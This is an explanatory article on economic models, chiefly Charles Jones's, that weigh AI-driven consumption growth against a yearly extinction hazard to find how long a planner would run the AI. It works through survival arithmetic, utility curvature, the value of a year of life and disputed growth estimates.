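# Economic models of how long to run a risky AI before stopping

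## The question, and how a yearly risk of extinction adds up

Several economists have built models in which advanced artificial intelligence speeds up growth but risks human extinction for as long as people use it. AI systems that can do research would produce new ideas faster than human scientists can, and consumption per person might rise by something like 10 percent a year instead of the 2 percent Americans are used to. But in each year the AI runs, there is some chance that it escapes human control and kills everyone. The question is how many years society should let the AI run if it can stop it at any time and keep the wealth gained so far.

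Charles I. Jones, a Stanford economist who works on long-run growth, gave the question its best-known form. According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he started with a rough calculation, done out of curiosity, and the result surprised him. He presented a model in May 2023 at Markus' Academy, a lecture series at Princeton. The working paper followed in November, when Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, set out the mathematics for the National Bureau of Economic Research, and the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version as Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024). (Jones later took leave from Stanford to join The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic, as SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task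 force* reports.)

The ingredients are older than the application. In 2016 Jones had already argued that a society may want to slow its growth as it gets richer, if new technologies cost lives, and the method for pricing those lives goes back at least to work by the economist Sherwin Rosen in 1988. Others have since taken up the trade-off. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a benevolent decision-maker would tolerate in exchange for faster growth after an AI takeover, and how much that decision-maker would pay to avoid the risk. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that humanity dies out, usually because of AI.)

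These models show which assumptions most affect when to stop running a risky AI. An economist assumes a growth rate, a yearly risk of extinction, and how people value consumption and survival, then calculates the stopping date that follows. The results should not be read as forecasts, and Jones calls the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent in his main example "completely made up". Using the models requires the arithmetic of a risk that recurs every year and a way of putting survival and consumption on the same scale.

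### From a yearly hazard to a total probability

The hazard rate, written δ, is the chance per year of extinction while the AI runs, given that humanity has survived so far. If the hazard rate is a constant 1 percent, people who have survived thirty years with the AI running face the same 1 percent chance of extinction in the next year as they did in the first.

To survive forty years, humanity has to survive each of them in turn, so the probability is 0.99 multiplied by itself forty times, or 66.9 percent. Economists usually let the danger act continuously instead of once a year. Cut each year into n short intervals, each with a chance δ/n of disaster, and the probability of surviving T years is (1 − δ/n) raised to the power nT. As the intervals shrink, this approaches

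S(T) = exp(−δT),

which for a 1 percent hazard and forty years gives 67.0 percent, almost the same as before. The cumulative risk, meaning the total probability of extinction over the whole run, is whatever remains: 1 − exp(−δT).

| Hazard rate per year | Cumulative risk after 10 years | After 40 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 63.2% |
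| 2% | 18.1% | 55.1% | 86.5% |

At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the risk of extinction over 40 years is 33 percent. It is less than 40 percent because each year's hazard applies only if humanity has survived until then. For short runs the difference is negligible, and one can simply multiply the hazard by the number of years. The total risk depends only on this product, so a century at 0.1 percent is exactly as dangerous as a decade at 1 percent. The chance of survival falls to one half after 0.693/δ years, where δ is the yearly hazard. This is about 69 years at a 1 percent hazard and 35 years at 2 percent.

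People who put numbers on AI risk seldom give a hazard rate. They give a probability for a period, or for no stated period at all, and a model of run length can't use such a figure until someone converts it. If p is the probability of extinction over n years and the danger is even throughout, then exp(−δn) = 1 − p, and hence

δ = −ln(1 − p) / n.

A 10 percent risk over a decade is a hazard of 0.1054 / 10, or about 1.05 percent a year. The same risk over a century is 0.105 percent a year. When the probability is large, dividing it by the number of years gives a hazard that is far too low. A 90 percent risk over a decade is a hazard of 23 percent a year, but the division gives 9 percent.

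Converting a total risk to a yearly rate can reveal differences between papers that use the same percentage. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes a total risk of 1 percent over the next two decades as a reasonable benchmark. He treats it as a one-time danger, but spread evenly over the twenty years it would be 0.05 percent a year. The lower of the two hazards in his model of run length is 1 percent a year, twenty times as large. Anyone who used the twenty-year total as a yearly rate in that model would get a very different stopping date.

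### Why a constant hazard always wins

For any constant positive δ, the chance of surviving T years, exp(−δT), approaches zero as T grows. At 1 percent a year, humanity's chance of lasting five hundred years is about 0.7 percent, and its chance of lasting a thousand is about 1 in 22,000. If the hazard is cut to 0.1 percent a year, the same odds apply to periods ten times as long. A safety programme that reduced the yearly risk to a tiny but permanent level would give humanity much more time, perhaps more than anybody cares about, but the chance of survival would still fall towards zero.

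When the hazard changes over time, the sum of all the hazards up to T (the area under the hazard curve) replaces δT in the formula, and the probability of surviving to T is the exponential of minus that sum. The probability of surviving for ever is therefore positive only if the sum stays finite as T grows, which happens when the hazard keeps falling fast enough.

The chance of surviving for ever depends on how fast the hazard falls, as two cases that both start at 1 percent a year show. In the first, the hazard halves every decade. Its sum over all future time is 0.01 × 10 / ln 2, or about 0.144, so the chance of surviving for ever is exp(−0.144), or 87 percent. In the second, the hazard is 1 percent divided by (1 + t/10), where t is the number of years. It also halves in the first decade, but then falls more and more slowly, reaching a tenth of its starting value after 90 years. Its sum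 up to year t, 0.1 × ln(1 + t/10), grows without limit, so the chance of survival falls to 79 percent after a century and 63 percent after a millennium, and keeps falling towards zero.

A halt makes the hazard fall all at once. In the basic model, it drops to zero on the day society stops the AI, so the cumulative hazard stays at δT and the probability of survival stays at exp(−δT) from then on. Stopping is so effective in the model because of the strong assumption that no hazard remains afterward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that much of this literature studies settings in which a world that has stopped developing is perfectly safe.

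### The planner and the worth of consumption

Economists assume the choice is made by a planner, an imagined decision-maker who maximises society's expected welfare. The planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive in each year, giving less weight to later years according to a discount rate ρ. If each of N people enjoys the same welfare u every year for ever, the discounted total is N × u / ρ. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the infinite future is therefore worth a hundred years of present welfare, and at 2 percent it is worth fifty.

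Jones notes that his planner treats an event certain to kill 10 percent of the population the same as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because each individual has a 10 percent chance of dying either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths in it, and a planner who agreed would accept less risk than Jones's does.

Next comes the worth of consumption itself. An extra thousand dollars a year changes the life of a poor person and hardly registers with a rich one, and the curvature γ says how quickly the value fades. Extra consumption is worth c^(−γ) per unit to someone who already consumes c. When consumption doubles, then, a further dollar is worth half as much as before if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. Adding up these contributions gives the standard utility function:

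u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ) when γ is not 1, and u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1.

With γ = 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare can rise without limit. Welfare has an upper limit when γ is above 1. If γ is 2, for instance, the consumption term is −1/c, which rises towards zero as consumption grows, so utility can't exceed ū.

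The constant ū matters here because the planner has to compare being alive with being dead. In most of economics it could be dropped, since adding the same number to every outcome changes no choice between them. Jones sets the utility of death at zero. That starting point is arbitrary, but given it, the utility of living must be positive, or the planner would regard extinction as no loss. With γ = 2, the term −1/c is negative at every level of consumption, so without a positive ū the planner would prefer death to any life, however rich. The constant therefore represents the value of being alive, and its size has to come from evidence about what people will give up to stay alive.

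### What a year of life is worth

Take a person with consumption c who faces a small chance ε of losing a year of life. Death counts as zero, so the expected loss is ε × u(c). The person could pay a small sum x to remove the danger, and giving up that consumption would cost x × u′(c), where u′(c) is the worth of one more dollar. The most the person would pay is the x at which the two are equal. This gives x/ε = u(c)/u′(c), the price in dollars of a whole year of life. Divide by c to express it in years of current consumption, and the result is the value of a year of life:

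v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

If welfare were proportional to consumption, v would be exactly 1, and a year of life would be worth what a person consumes in it. Curvature raises v because each extra dollar adds less welfare than the one before. The year's value is measured against the last dollars a person spends, which go on things of little importance, but the year also includes the food and shelter bought with the first dollars.

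For the number, Jones turns to the value of a statistical life, the yardstick by which American agencies judge safety rules. It prices small reductions in risk and says nothing about what any named person is worth. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and $10 million is the value. Jones assigns it to a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live:

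$10,000,000 / 40 = $250,000 for each year of life.

He puts consumption per person in the United States at about $40,000 a year. The ratio is 6.25, which he rounds to 6.

The dollar figures are out of date, but the ratio has changed little because the value of a statistical life and consumption per person have both grown. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists values of $10.2 million for 2017 and $14.2 million for 2025. Consumption per person was $40,662 and $61,285 in those years, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures per capita*. Dividing the value by consumption and then by 40 years, as before, gives 6.3 for 2017 and 5.8 for 2025. Jones's 2025 paper uses a value of $10 million and consumption of $56,000, and finds that a remaining life is worth about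 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 for each of 40 years. That figure is lower mostly because it combines an old round number with recent spending. With the department's 2023 value of $13.2 million, the ratio is 5.9.

The division by 40 raises a more serious doubt. It values a year of life four decades away as much as the coming year, although the model's planner discounts the future. If the 40-year-old discounts too, at 1 percent a year, the forty years are worth about 33 present years, and the value of each present year rises to about $303,000 of the $10 million, or 7.6 years of consumption. At 2 percent, it is about 9 years of consumption. These differences matter because the model's stopping rule compares v with the ratio of growth to hazard.

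If consumption is measured in units of its current level, c = 1 today and the formula for v reduces to ū + 1/(1 − γ), or to ū when γ is 1. Setting this equal to 6, the value of v for today's American, gives the constant ū in the second column below. The remaining values follow from the same utility function, with today's consumption set at $40,000.

| Curvature γ | Constant ū | Highest possible utility (today's is 6) | v if consumption doubles | Consumption at which life is worth zero |
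|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | no limit | 6.7 | about $100 a year |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 13 | about $5,700 a year |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 25.5 | about $11,100 a year |

The third column explains much of the caution that comes with curvature. With γ = 2, an average American already has six sevenths of all the welfare that consumption can provide, so unlimited wealth would add only a sixth to that person's current welfare. With γ = 3, it would add a twelfth. Extinction would take away all of that person's current welfare, which is the full 6.

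The last column shows that the function is implausible at low levels of consumption. Many people in poor countries consume less than $5,700 a year, and even more consume less than $11,100, yet they plainly don't regard their lives as worthless. Jones cites a related point from Rosen, that v should perhaps never fall below 1, because anyone would value a year of life at least as much as the consumption it allows. These problems don't affect a calculation that starts from American living standards and only moves upwards, but they make the curve a poor guide to how much risk the world's poorest people would accept.

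## The basic model and its stopping rule

In Jones's first model the planner makes a single choice, the run length T. Consumption per person grows at rate g for as long as the AI runs, and so reaches

c = c0 × exp(gT),

where c0 is consumption today. Humanity survives the run with probability exp(−δT). If g is 10 percent a year and δ is 1 percent, a run of ten years multiplies consumption by 2.7 and leaves a 90.5 percent chance that anybody is alive to enjoy it.

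The survivors then consume c every year for ever, which is worth N × u(c) / ρ to the planner. Since extinction counts as zero, expected welfare is the chance of survival times that amount:

EU(T) = exp(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c0 × exp(gT)).

A longer run lowers the first factor and raises the last. The planner chooses the T that maximizes the product.

Jones calls this model "essentially static" because all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, rather than over T years. If the planner picks a T of 40, humanity either dies out immediately, with a probability of 33 percent, or becomes 55 times richer and stays at that level. T measures how intensively people use the AI as much as how long they use it. Markus' Academy (2023), summarizing Jones's lecture, describes the planner's choice as one of intensity, which readers can think of as years of use.

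In later talks, Jones turned the choice into a single gamble. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) calls it "The Oppenheimer Question", after the physicists who worried that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. In this gamble, AI will raise growth to 10 percent a year if nothing goes wrong, but there is a one-time chance that it kills everyone, and the audience has to say how large a chance it would accept. Measuring the choice in years is still convenient because it keeps growth and risk in fixed proportion.

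For simplicity, the model also assumes that consumption never rises again after the AI is halted, and that it stays at c0 forever if the planner refuses the AI. This favours the AI, because the model compares it with stagnation instead of the usual 2 percent annual growth that Americans could expect without it.

### What one more year costs and brings

In Jones's calibration, today's average American consumes $40,000 a year and values a year of life at six times that, or $240,000. One more year of AI at 10 percent growth adds $4,000 to what this person can spend in every future year. A 1 percent hazard means that running the AI for that year also carries a 1 percent chance of losing all those future years, an expected loss of $2,400 for each one. The gain is larger, so the planner runs the AI. At a 2 percent hazard, the expected loss is $4,800, which exceeds the gain, so the planner leaves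 it off.

The comparison changes as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, someone who consumes $2.2 million a year, about 55 times as much as an American today, values a year of life at ten times consumption, or $22 million. Another year of AI would add $220,000 to each future year. A 1 percent chance of extinction is now also an expected loss of $220,000 in each future year, so the planner stops because the gain no longer exceeds the loss.

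The general rule comes from asking how expected welfare changes when the run gets slightly longer. Survival becomes less likely at the rate δ, which puts the whole of u(c) at risk. Consumption rises by g × c, and each unit of it is worth u′(c). By the product rule,

dEU/dT = exp(−δT) × (N/ρ) × [g × c × u′(c) − δ × u(c)].

Everything in front of the bracket is positive, so only the sign of the bracket matters. A longer run pays as long as g × c × u′(c) is greater than δ × u(c). Dividing both by δ × c × u′(c) leaves g/δ on one side and u(c)/(u′(c) × c) on the other, and the second expression is the value of a year of life, v(c). The planner therefore stops at the consumption level c* where

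v(c*) = g/δ.

Under this rule, society should run the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the benefit-cost ratio. If the AI brings 10 percent growth, that ratio is 10 at a 1 percent hazard and 5 at a 2 percent hazard.

The rule sets a level of consumption at which to stop, and the date depends on how fast consumption reaches that level. A planner with logarithmic utility who could reconsider after surviving twenty years of a forty-year run would continue for the other twenty, because the stopping condition doesn't depend on the risk already survived. Those remaining years carry a further 18 percent risk of extinction, which people who now consume 7.4 times as much as they did at the start would judge worth taking.

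Setting a derivative to zero can find the worst choice as well as the best. Here it finds the best if v rises with consumption, which it does whenever γ is 1 or more. Growth then raises v until it reaches g/δ, after which each further year of running the AI lowers expected welfare. The rule breaks down when γ is below 1. For example, if γ is 0.5 and v starts at 6, v falls towards 2 as people get richer. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, g/δ is 10, so v never reaches it and the AI is worth running for ever. Expected welfare then grows without limit, even though the chance that anyone survives falls towards zero. Jones concentrates on γ of 1 or more, the range also used in much of macroeconomics.

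### Why population and the discount rate drop out

N and ρ appear in the formula for expected welfare but not in the stopping rule, because N/ρ multiplies the cost and the gain alike. All N people bear the risk and get the extra consumption. With a hundred million people and a discount rate of 2 percent, N/ρ is five billion. The planner multiplies both the $2,400 loss and the $4,000 gain of the earlier example by that number, so the gain is still larger.

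The discount rate does not change when Jones's planner stops, even though the planner counts the generations that extinction would prevent. If humanity survives, those generations also inherit permanently higher consumption. Cutting the discount rate from 2 percent to 1 percent therefore doubles both what extinction would destroy and what growth would bring. Steady population growth makes no difference either, since it has the same effect as a lower discount rate.

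The discount rate cancels out because the static model assumes that the danger and the wealth arrive at the same moment. In a model where time passes, people face some of the risk before they have most of the wealth, so the discount rate affects the answer.

### The formulas for consumption and run length

To get numbers, put the standard utility function into v. For γ above 1 this gives v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1), and for γ = 1 it gives v(c) = ū + ln c. Setting each equal to g/δ and solving for consumption yields

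c* = [(g/δ + 1/(γ−1)) / ū]^(1/(γ−1)) when γ is above 1, and

c* = exp(g/δ − ū) when γ = 1.

Since consumption grows from c0 to c* at rate g, the run length is

T* = ln(c*/c0) / g.

If this comes out negative, the best run is zero.

The logarithmic case reduces to something one can do in one's head. Today's value of a year of life is v(c0) = ū + ln c0, and at the stopping point ū + ln c* equals g/δ. Subtracting the first from the second gives ln(c*/c0) = g/δ − v(c0), and dividing by g gives

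T* = 1/δ − v(c0)/g.

The first term is the average time humanity would last if it never stopped the AI, which is 100 years at a 1 percent hazard. The second term is 6/0.10, or 60 years. Subtracting the second from the first gives Jones's result of running the AI for 40 years. At a 2 percent hazard, the first term falls to 50 years and the difference is minus 10, so the planner never starts the AI.

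Written this way, the formula also shows that the length of the run depends heavily on the value of 6 for v(c0). Each additional unit of v(c0) shortens the run by ten years. Jones's own arithmetic gave 6.25 before rounding, which gives a run of 37.5 years. If the 40-year-old whose life he prices discounts the future at 1 percent a year, v(c0) is about 7.6 and the run lasts 24 years, with a cumulative risk of 21 percent. At a discount rate of 2 percent, v(c0) is about 9.1, the run lasts 9 years and the risk is 9 percent. So the discount rate can still affect the result through the measurement of v, even though it drops out of the stopping rule. The headline figure of 40 years is therefore less certain than it looks, even for a reader who accepts the growth rate, the hazard and the logarithmic utility.

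### Jones's numbers

Jones sets the growth rate at 10 percent a year, which he acknowledges gives AI the benefit of the doubt. In the type of growth model he favours, growth depends on how fast the number of researchers rises, and 10 percent growth would require that number to rise at least five times as fast as it does now. He combines this growth rate with hazards of 1 and 2 percent, sets v(c0) at 6 throughout, and tries three values of curvature.

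| Curvature γ | Consumption multiplies by (δ = 1%) | Run length (δ = 1%) | Cumulative risk (δ = 1%) | Run length (δ = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 years | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 years | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 years | 2% | 0 |

At a 1 percent hazard, the value of a year of life, v, has to rise from 6 to 10 in every row, and the rows differ only in how much consumption must grow to raise it that far. With γ = 1, v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so it gains one unit each time consumption multiplies by 2.718. A gain of four units requires exp(4), or 54.6, times as much consumption, which takes 40 years if consumption grows 10 percent a year.

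If today's consumption is 1 and γ = 2, then ū = 7 and v(c) = 7c − 1. This equals 10 when c = 11/7, or 1.57. Consumption reaches that level after ln(1.57)/0.10 = 4.5 years. The cumulative risk over that time is 1 − exp(−0.045), or 4.4 percent.

With γ = 3, ū is 6.5 and v(c) = 6.5c² − 0.5. Now c² has to reach 10.5/6.5, so consumption needs to rise by only 27 percent, which takes 2.4 years.

In the first row, the planner with logarithmic utility accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in exchange for a 55-fold increase from current American living standards. By comparison, American output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, Jones notes, and living standards in the United States are around 50 times those of the least developed countries.

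Jones doesn't defend that choice. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) calls the exercise a toy model and says there was no way he would take such a gamble, so "I'm not log utility at all". He sensibly works backwards, using his refusal of the gamble to rule out log utility for himself. Economists routinely use logarithmic utility in problems where consumption changes by a few percent, and in those problems the choice between a curvature of 1 and of 2 seldom seems important. Considering a gamble this large helps people judge which curvature fits their own preferences.

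Growiec and Prettner find the same division in their own model. When curvature is above 1, their planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much the AI speeds up growth. When curvature is 1 or below, the planner tolerates far more risk, and how much depends strongly on the growth rate.

### How much the planner gains

A table of best choices doesn't show how much better they are than the alternatives. To show this, we calculated the figures below by putting other run lengths into the formula for expected welfare, using Jones's case of 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard. We left out N/ρ, so refusing the AI scores 6 in every column.

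| Run length | Cumulative risk | Expected welfare, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0% | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 years | 4.9% | 6.18 | 6.08 | 6.01 |
| 10 years | 9.5% | 6.33 | 6.00 | 5.82 |
| 20 years | 18.1% | 6.55 | 5.62 | 5.31 |
| 40 years | 33.0% | 6.70 | 4.68 | 4.36 |
| 60 years | 45.1% | 6.59 | 3.84 | 3.57 |

The entry for 40 years with γ = 1 comes from multiplying survivors' welfare, 6 + ln 54.6 = 10, by the 67 percent chance of survival, which gives 6.70. That is 12 percent better than never using the AI, a small gain for a one-in-three chance of extinction.

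The first column is also rather flat near its peak. Stopping after 20 years instead of the recommended 40 still achieves 6.55. It gives up a little over a fifth of the gain and cuts the risk of extinction from 33 to 18 percent. The model favors 40 years only narrowly, so anyone who suspects that extinction is even slightly worse than Jones's planner assumes would have good reason to stop well before then.

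With more curvature, the possible gains from running the AI are smaller and the possible losses much larger. With γ = 2, the best run raises expected welfare by 1.4 percent, and a run of ten years erases that gain. With γ = 3, the best run raises it by 0.7 percent. If society followed the 40-year recommendation and γ was really 2, expected welfare would fall 22 percent, from 6 to 4.68. Overshooting by decades is far worse than refusing the AI altogether, which would forgo only the 1.4 percent gain at γ = 2.

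### Whether to start at all

At the 2 percent hazard, all three run lengths are zero. The condition for starting is the stopping rule applied to the present. The first moment of use pays only if the bracket in the derivative is positive at today's consumption, and that requires

g > δ × v(c0).

When v(c0) is 6, an AI is worth starting only if the growth rate is more than six times the hazard. For example, an AI that brings 10 percent growth is worth starting only if the hazard is below 1.67 percent a year.

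Curvature, γ, doesn't appear in this condition. It determines how quickly v rises once growth begins, and hence how long the run lasts, but not whether v is already too high on the first day. This is because Jones picks a new ū for each γ so that v(c0) always matches the value of 6 observed in the United States. If he had kept ū at 6 while raising γ from 1 to 2, v(c0) would have dropped to 5, and the 2 percent hazard would have been exactly at the borderline.

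Present living standards affect the decision because v(c0) rises with them. With γ = 2, a society that already consumed 57 percent more than today's Americans would value a year of life at ten times its consumption, and would refuse an AI with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard. Today's Americans would run the same AI until their consumption reached that level, then stop.

The starting condition rests on firmer evidence than the run length does, because it uses the value of a year of life at today's living standards, where economists can observe what people pay for safety. The run length depends on how v behaves at higher levels of consumption, up to 55 times today's in the logarithmic case, and the only guide there is the assumed shape of the utility function. Even the starting condition requires some extrapolation, because the value of a statistical life is estimated from risks of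 around 1 in 10,000, and a hazard of 1 percent a year is a hundred times as large. People may well demand more compensation per unit of risk when the risk is that big, which would push the highest acceptable hazard below 1.67 percent.

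## Why the answer swings with curvature, growth and hazard

At 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, Jones's planner runs the AI for 40 years with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) but only 4.5 years when the curvature γ is 2. The planner stops when the value of a year of life, v, reaches 10, which happens much sooner when γ is 2. As consumption grows, v rises with its logarithm when γ is 1, linearly when γ is 2, and with its square when γ is 3.

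The difference comes from the denominator of v, u′(c) × c, which measures how much welfare people gain from a given percentage rise in consumption. With logarithmic utility, doubling consumption leaves the denominator unchanged and raises the welfare from a year of life from 6 to 6.7, so v also rises to 6.7. With γ = 2, doubling consumption raises welfare only from 6 to 6.5 but halves the denominator, so v rises to 13. The planner then has much less reason to risk anything for further growth, because the same percentage rise in consumption adds half as much welfare as before.

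Differentiating v gives the speed of the rise:

dv / d(ln c) = 1 + (γ − 1) × v.

At today's v of 6, the right-hand side is 1 for logarithmic utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 13 for γ = 3. A first year of 10 percent growth therefore raises v by about 0.1, 0.7 or 1.3, respectively. Because v is already well above 1, a modest change in γ greatly changes how long v takes to reach 10.

### Curvature below 1

When γ is below 1, v equals ū × c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ). The first term shrinks toward zero as consumption grows, so v approaches 1/(1−γ). If g/δ is above that limit, v stays below g/δ once consumption is high enough, and a longer run always beats a shorter one.

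The same condition follows from comparing two rates. In a long run, survivors' welfare grows at about (1−γ) × g a year, while the chance of survival shrinks at δ. With γ = 0.5, 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, these rates are 5 percent and 1 percent, so expected welfare grows by about 4 percent a year forever. After 500 years, the chance that anyone is alive is 0.7 percent, yet expected welfare is about 160 million times its starting level. No finite run is best, because a longer one gives higher expected welfare. Running the AI forever isn't best either, because it makes extinction certain and leaves nobody to enjoy the wealth.

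The condition for starting also becomes unreliable. At a 2 percent hazard, g/δ is 5 and today's v is 6, so the first years of use lower expected welfare. With γ = 0.5, expected welfare falls for nearly six years, returns to its original level after about eleven, and then rises without limit. The stopping rule, v = g/δ, is met when expected welfare is lowest, so following it gives the worst possible run.

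If v starts at 6, it rises with consumption for any γ above 5/6, not only for γ above 1. With γ = 0.9, it climbs from 6 towards 10. A planner facing 10 percent growth and a 1.25 percent hazard would then stop when v reached 8, after 69 years and with a cumulative risk of 58 percent. If the hazard were 1 percent or less, no finite run would be best. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *New Things Under the Sun*, describes such a society as one that may always choose to roll the dice again.

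### Why a safer AI can mean more total risk

One might expect a lower yearly hazard to lower the total chance of extinction. Whether it does depends on how much longer the planner runs the AI in response. With logarithmic utility the run length is 1/δ − v(c0)/g, and multiplying by δ gives the cumulative hazard:

δT* = 1 − v(c0) × δ/g.

As the hazard δ falls towards zero, δ multiplied by the length of the run rises towards 1, so the cumulative risk rises towards 1 − exp(−1), or 63 percent. Halving the hazard from 1 percent to 0.5 percent makes the run three and a half times as long, from 40 years to 140.

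With γ = 2, the run length is ln((g/δ + 1)/7)/g. It also grows as the hazard δ falls, but only with the logarithm of g/δ, which is too slow to offset the lower hazard when δ is small. The table applies both formulas to 10 percent growth and today's v of 6.

| Hazard rate per year | Run length, γ = 1 | Cumulative risk, γ = 1 | Run length, γ = 2 | Cumulative risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 6.7 years | 9.5% | 0.9 years | 1.4% |
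| 1% | 40 years | 33% | 4.5 years | 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 years | 50% | 11 years | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 940 years | 61% | 27 years | 2.6% |
| 0.01% | 9,940 years | 63% | 50 years | 0.5% |

For γ = 2, the planner's total risk peaks at about 5.4 percent, when the hazard is about 0.6 percent a year and the run lasts a little over nine years. Below that hazard, making the AI safer also lowers the total risk.

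Both planners gain from a lower hazard, even when they end up taking more risk. The logarithmic planner's expected welfare is 39 at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, compared with 6.7 at 1 percent. But the figure of 39 assumes 940 years of 10 percent growth, which would multiply consumption by a 41-digit number. The 63 percent limit shows how the logarithm behaves at extremes and is a poor guide to how much risk anyone should accept.

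For a given γ and v(c0), the total risk depends only on the ratio g/δ. Growth of 5 percent with a hazard of 0.5 percent leads to the same total risk as Jones's 10 percent and 1 percent, although the run takes twice as long. The planner with γ = 2 therefore never accepts more than a 5.4 percent risk of extinction, whatever the growth and hazard. With γ = 3, the maximum is 2.9 percent. At a 1 percent hazard, raising growth from 10 to 30 percent lengthens the run with γ = 2 only from 4.5 years to 5.

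### Evidence on curvature and the value of life

Curvature therefore matters more than any other input once the AI is worth starting, yet the model's literature offers the least direct evidence for it. Jones points to common practice in macroeconomics and notes that with curvature at 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for immediate infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. His 2025 paper on safety spending simply sets curvature at 2.

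One way to measure γ might be to look at how much more people pay for safety as they get richer. The dollar value of a year of life is v × c. The formula for the speed of v implies that this value rises by γ + 1/v percent when consumption rises by 1 percent. At today's v, the increase is 1.17 percent with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and 2.17 percent with γ = 2. Researchers could in principle tell the two cases apart with studies that compare the value of a statistical life across incomes.

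The U.S. Department of Transportation assumes that the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to real income. In the model, that would put γ at 5/6 and keep v at 6 however rich people became. A planner who took this literally would never start an AI with g/δ below 6 and never stop one with g/δ above 6. But the department needs only a rule for updating its figure from year to year, while Jones's planner has to know what people would pay for safety at several times today's income. The near-constant ratio of the official figure to consumption since 2017 is also poor evidence for a low γ, because it largely results from the department's updating rule.

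Longer-term trends suggest that v rises. Clancy reports that drugs and medical devices rose from around 2 percent of American patents to over 10 percent. He also cites an estimate that the yearly cost of complying with major US social regulations grew from almost nothing in 1970 to $1 trillion in 2018. People seem to devote more of their resources to staying alive as they get richer. But medicine has also become more effective and the population older, so we can't tell from these trends whether γ is nearer 1 or 2.

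The starting value v(c0) is better measured, but estimates still range from 4.5 to about 9, depending on the figures and the discounting. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, moving from the lower value to the higher cuts the run from 55 years to 10 under logarithmic utility, and from 6.9 years to about 1 with γ = 2. The higher value also halves the highest hazard at which the planner would start, from 2.2 percent to 1.1 percent.

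### How fast would the economy grow?

Jones's 10 percent growth rate is disputed. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They point out that even 4.7 percent would double incomes in 15 years. They accept that AI capabilities are growing explosively, and that standard theory allows economic growth to explode too. But they think this would require automation to spread quickly across the whole economy, people to keep spending heavily on what machines produce, firms to have buyers for the extra output, and automated research to speed up technology itself, all at the same time and without cyber incidents that destroy much of the value.

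Jones has also become cautious about timing. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he says faster growth is distinctly possible but expects it to be slowed by "weak links", the tasks that still hold production back after machines have become very good at the others. He notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times more productive. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Forecasters are also sceptical. According to Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, a survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues found that only AI industry insiders expected growth above 4 percent a year even if AI progressed rapidly.

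There are also serious arguments that growth could explode. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. Better technology makes research in other fields more productive, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere makes growth rise to infinity within six years (a singularity). The result depends on how strong the loops are, and Moll and Imas doubt that link between automated research and the wider economy.

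Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe an extreme scenario in which growth reaches 15 percent by 2030 without such a research explosion. AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and most of the gain comes from production rather than new ideas. They assign no probability to this scenario and leave catastrophic risk out of the model. Their modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

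The table treats these figures as growth in consumption per person and applies the condition for starting, g > 6δ. The last column shows the highest acceptable hazard as a risk over ten years of use.

| Growth rate with AI | Where the figure comes from | Highest hazard worth starting | The same hazard over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Upper limit for most groups in the survey that Klement describes | 0.67% a year | 6.4% |
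| 5% | Top of the baseline that Moll and Imas suggest | 0.83% a year | 8.0% |
| 10% | Jones's original assumption | 1.67% a year | 15.4% |
| 15% | Extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues | 2.5% a year | 22.1% |

In the basic model, the best choice at 5 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard is never to start, for any curvature of 1 or more. An extra year of AI would let an average American spend $2,000 more in each future year, but the expected loss would be $2,400.

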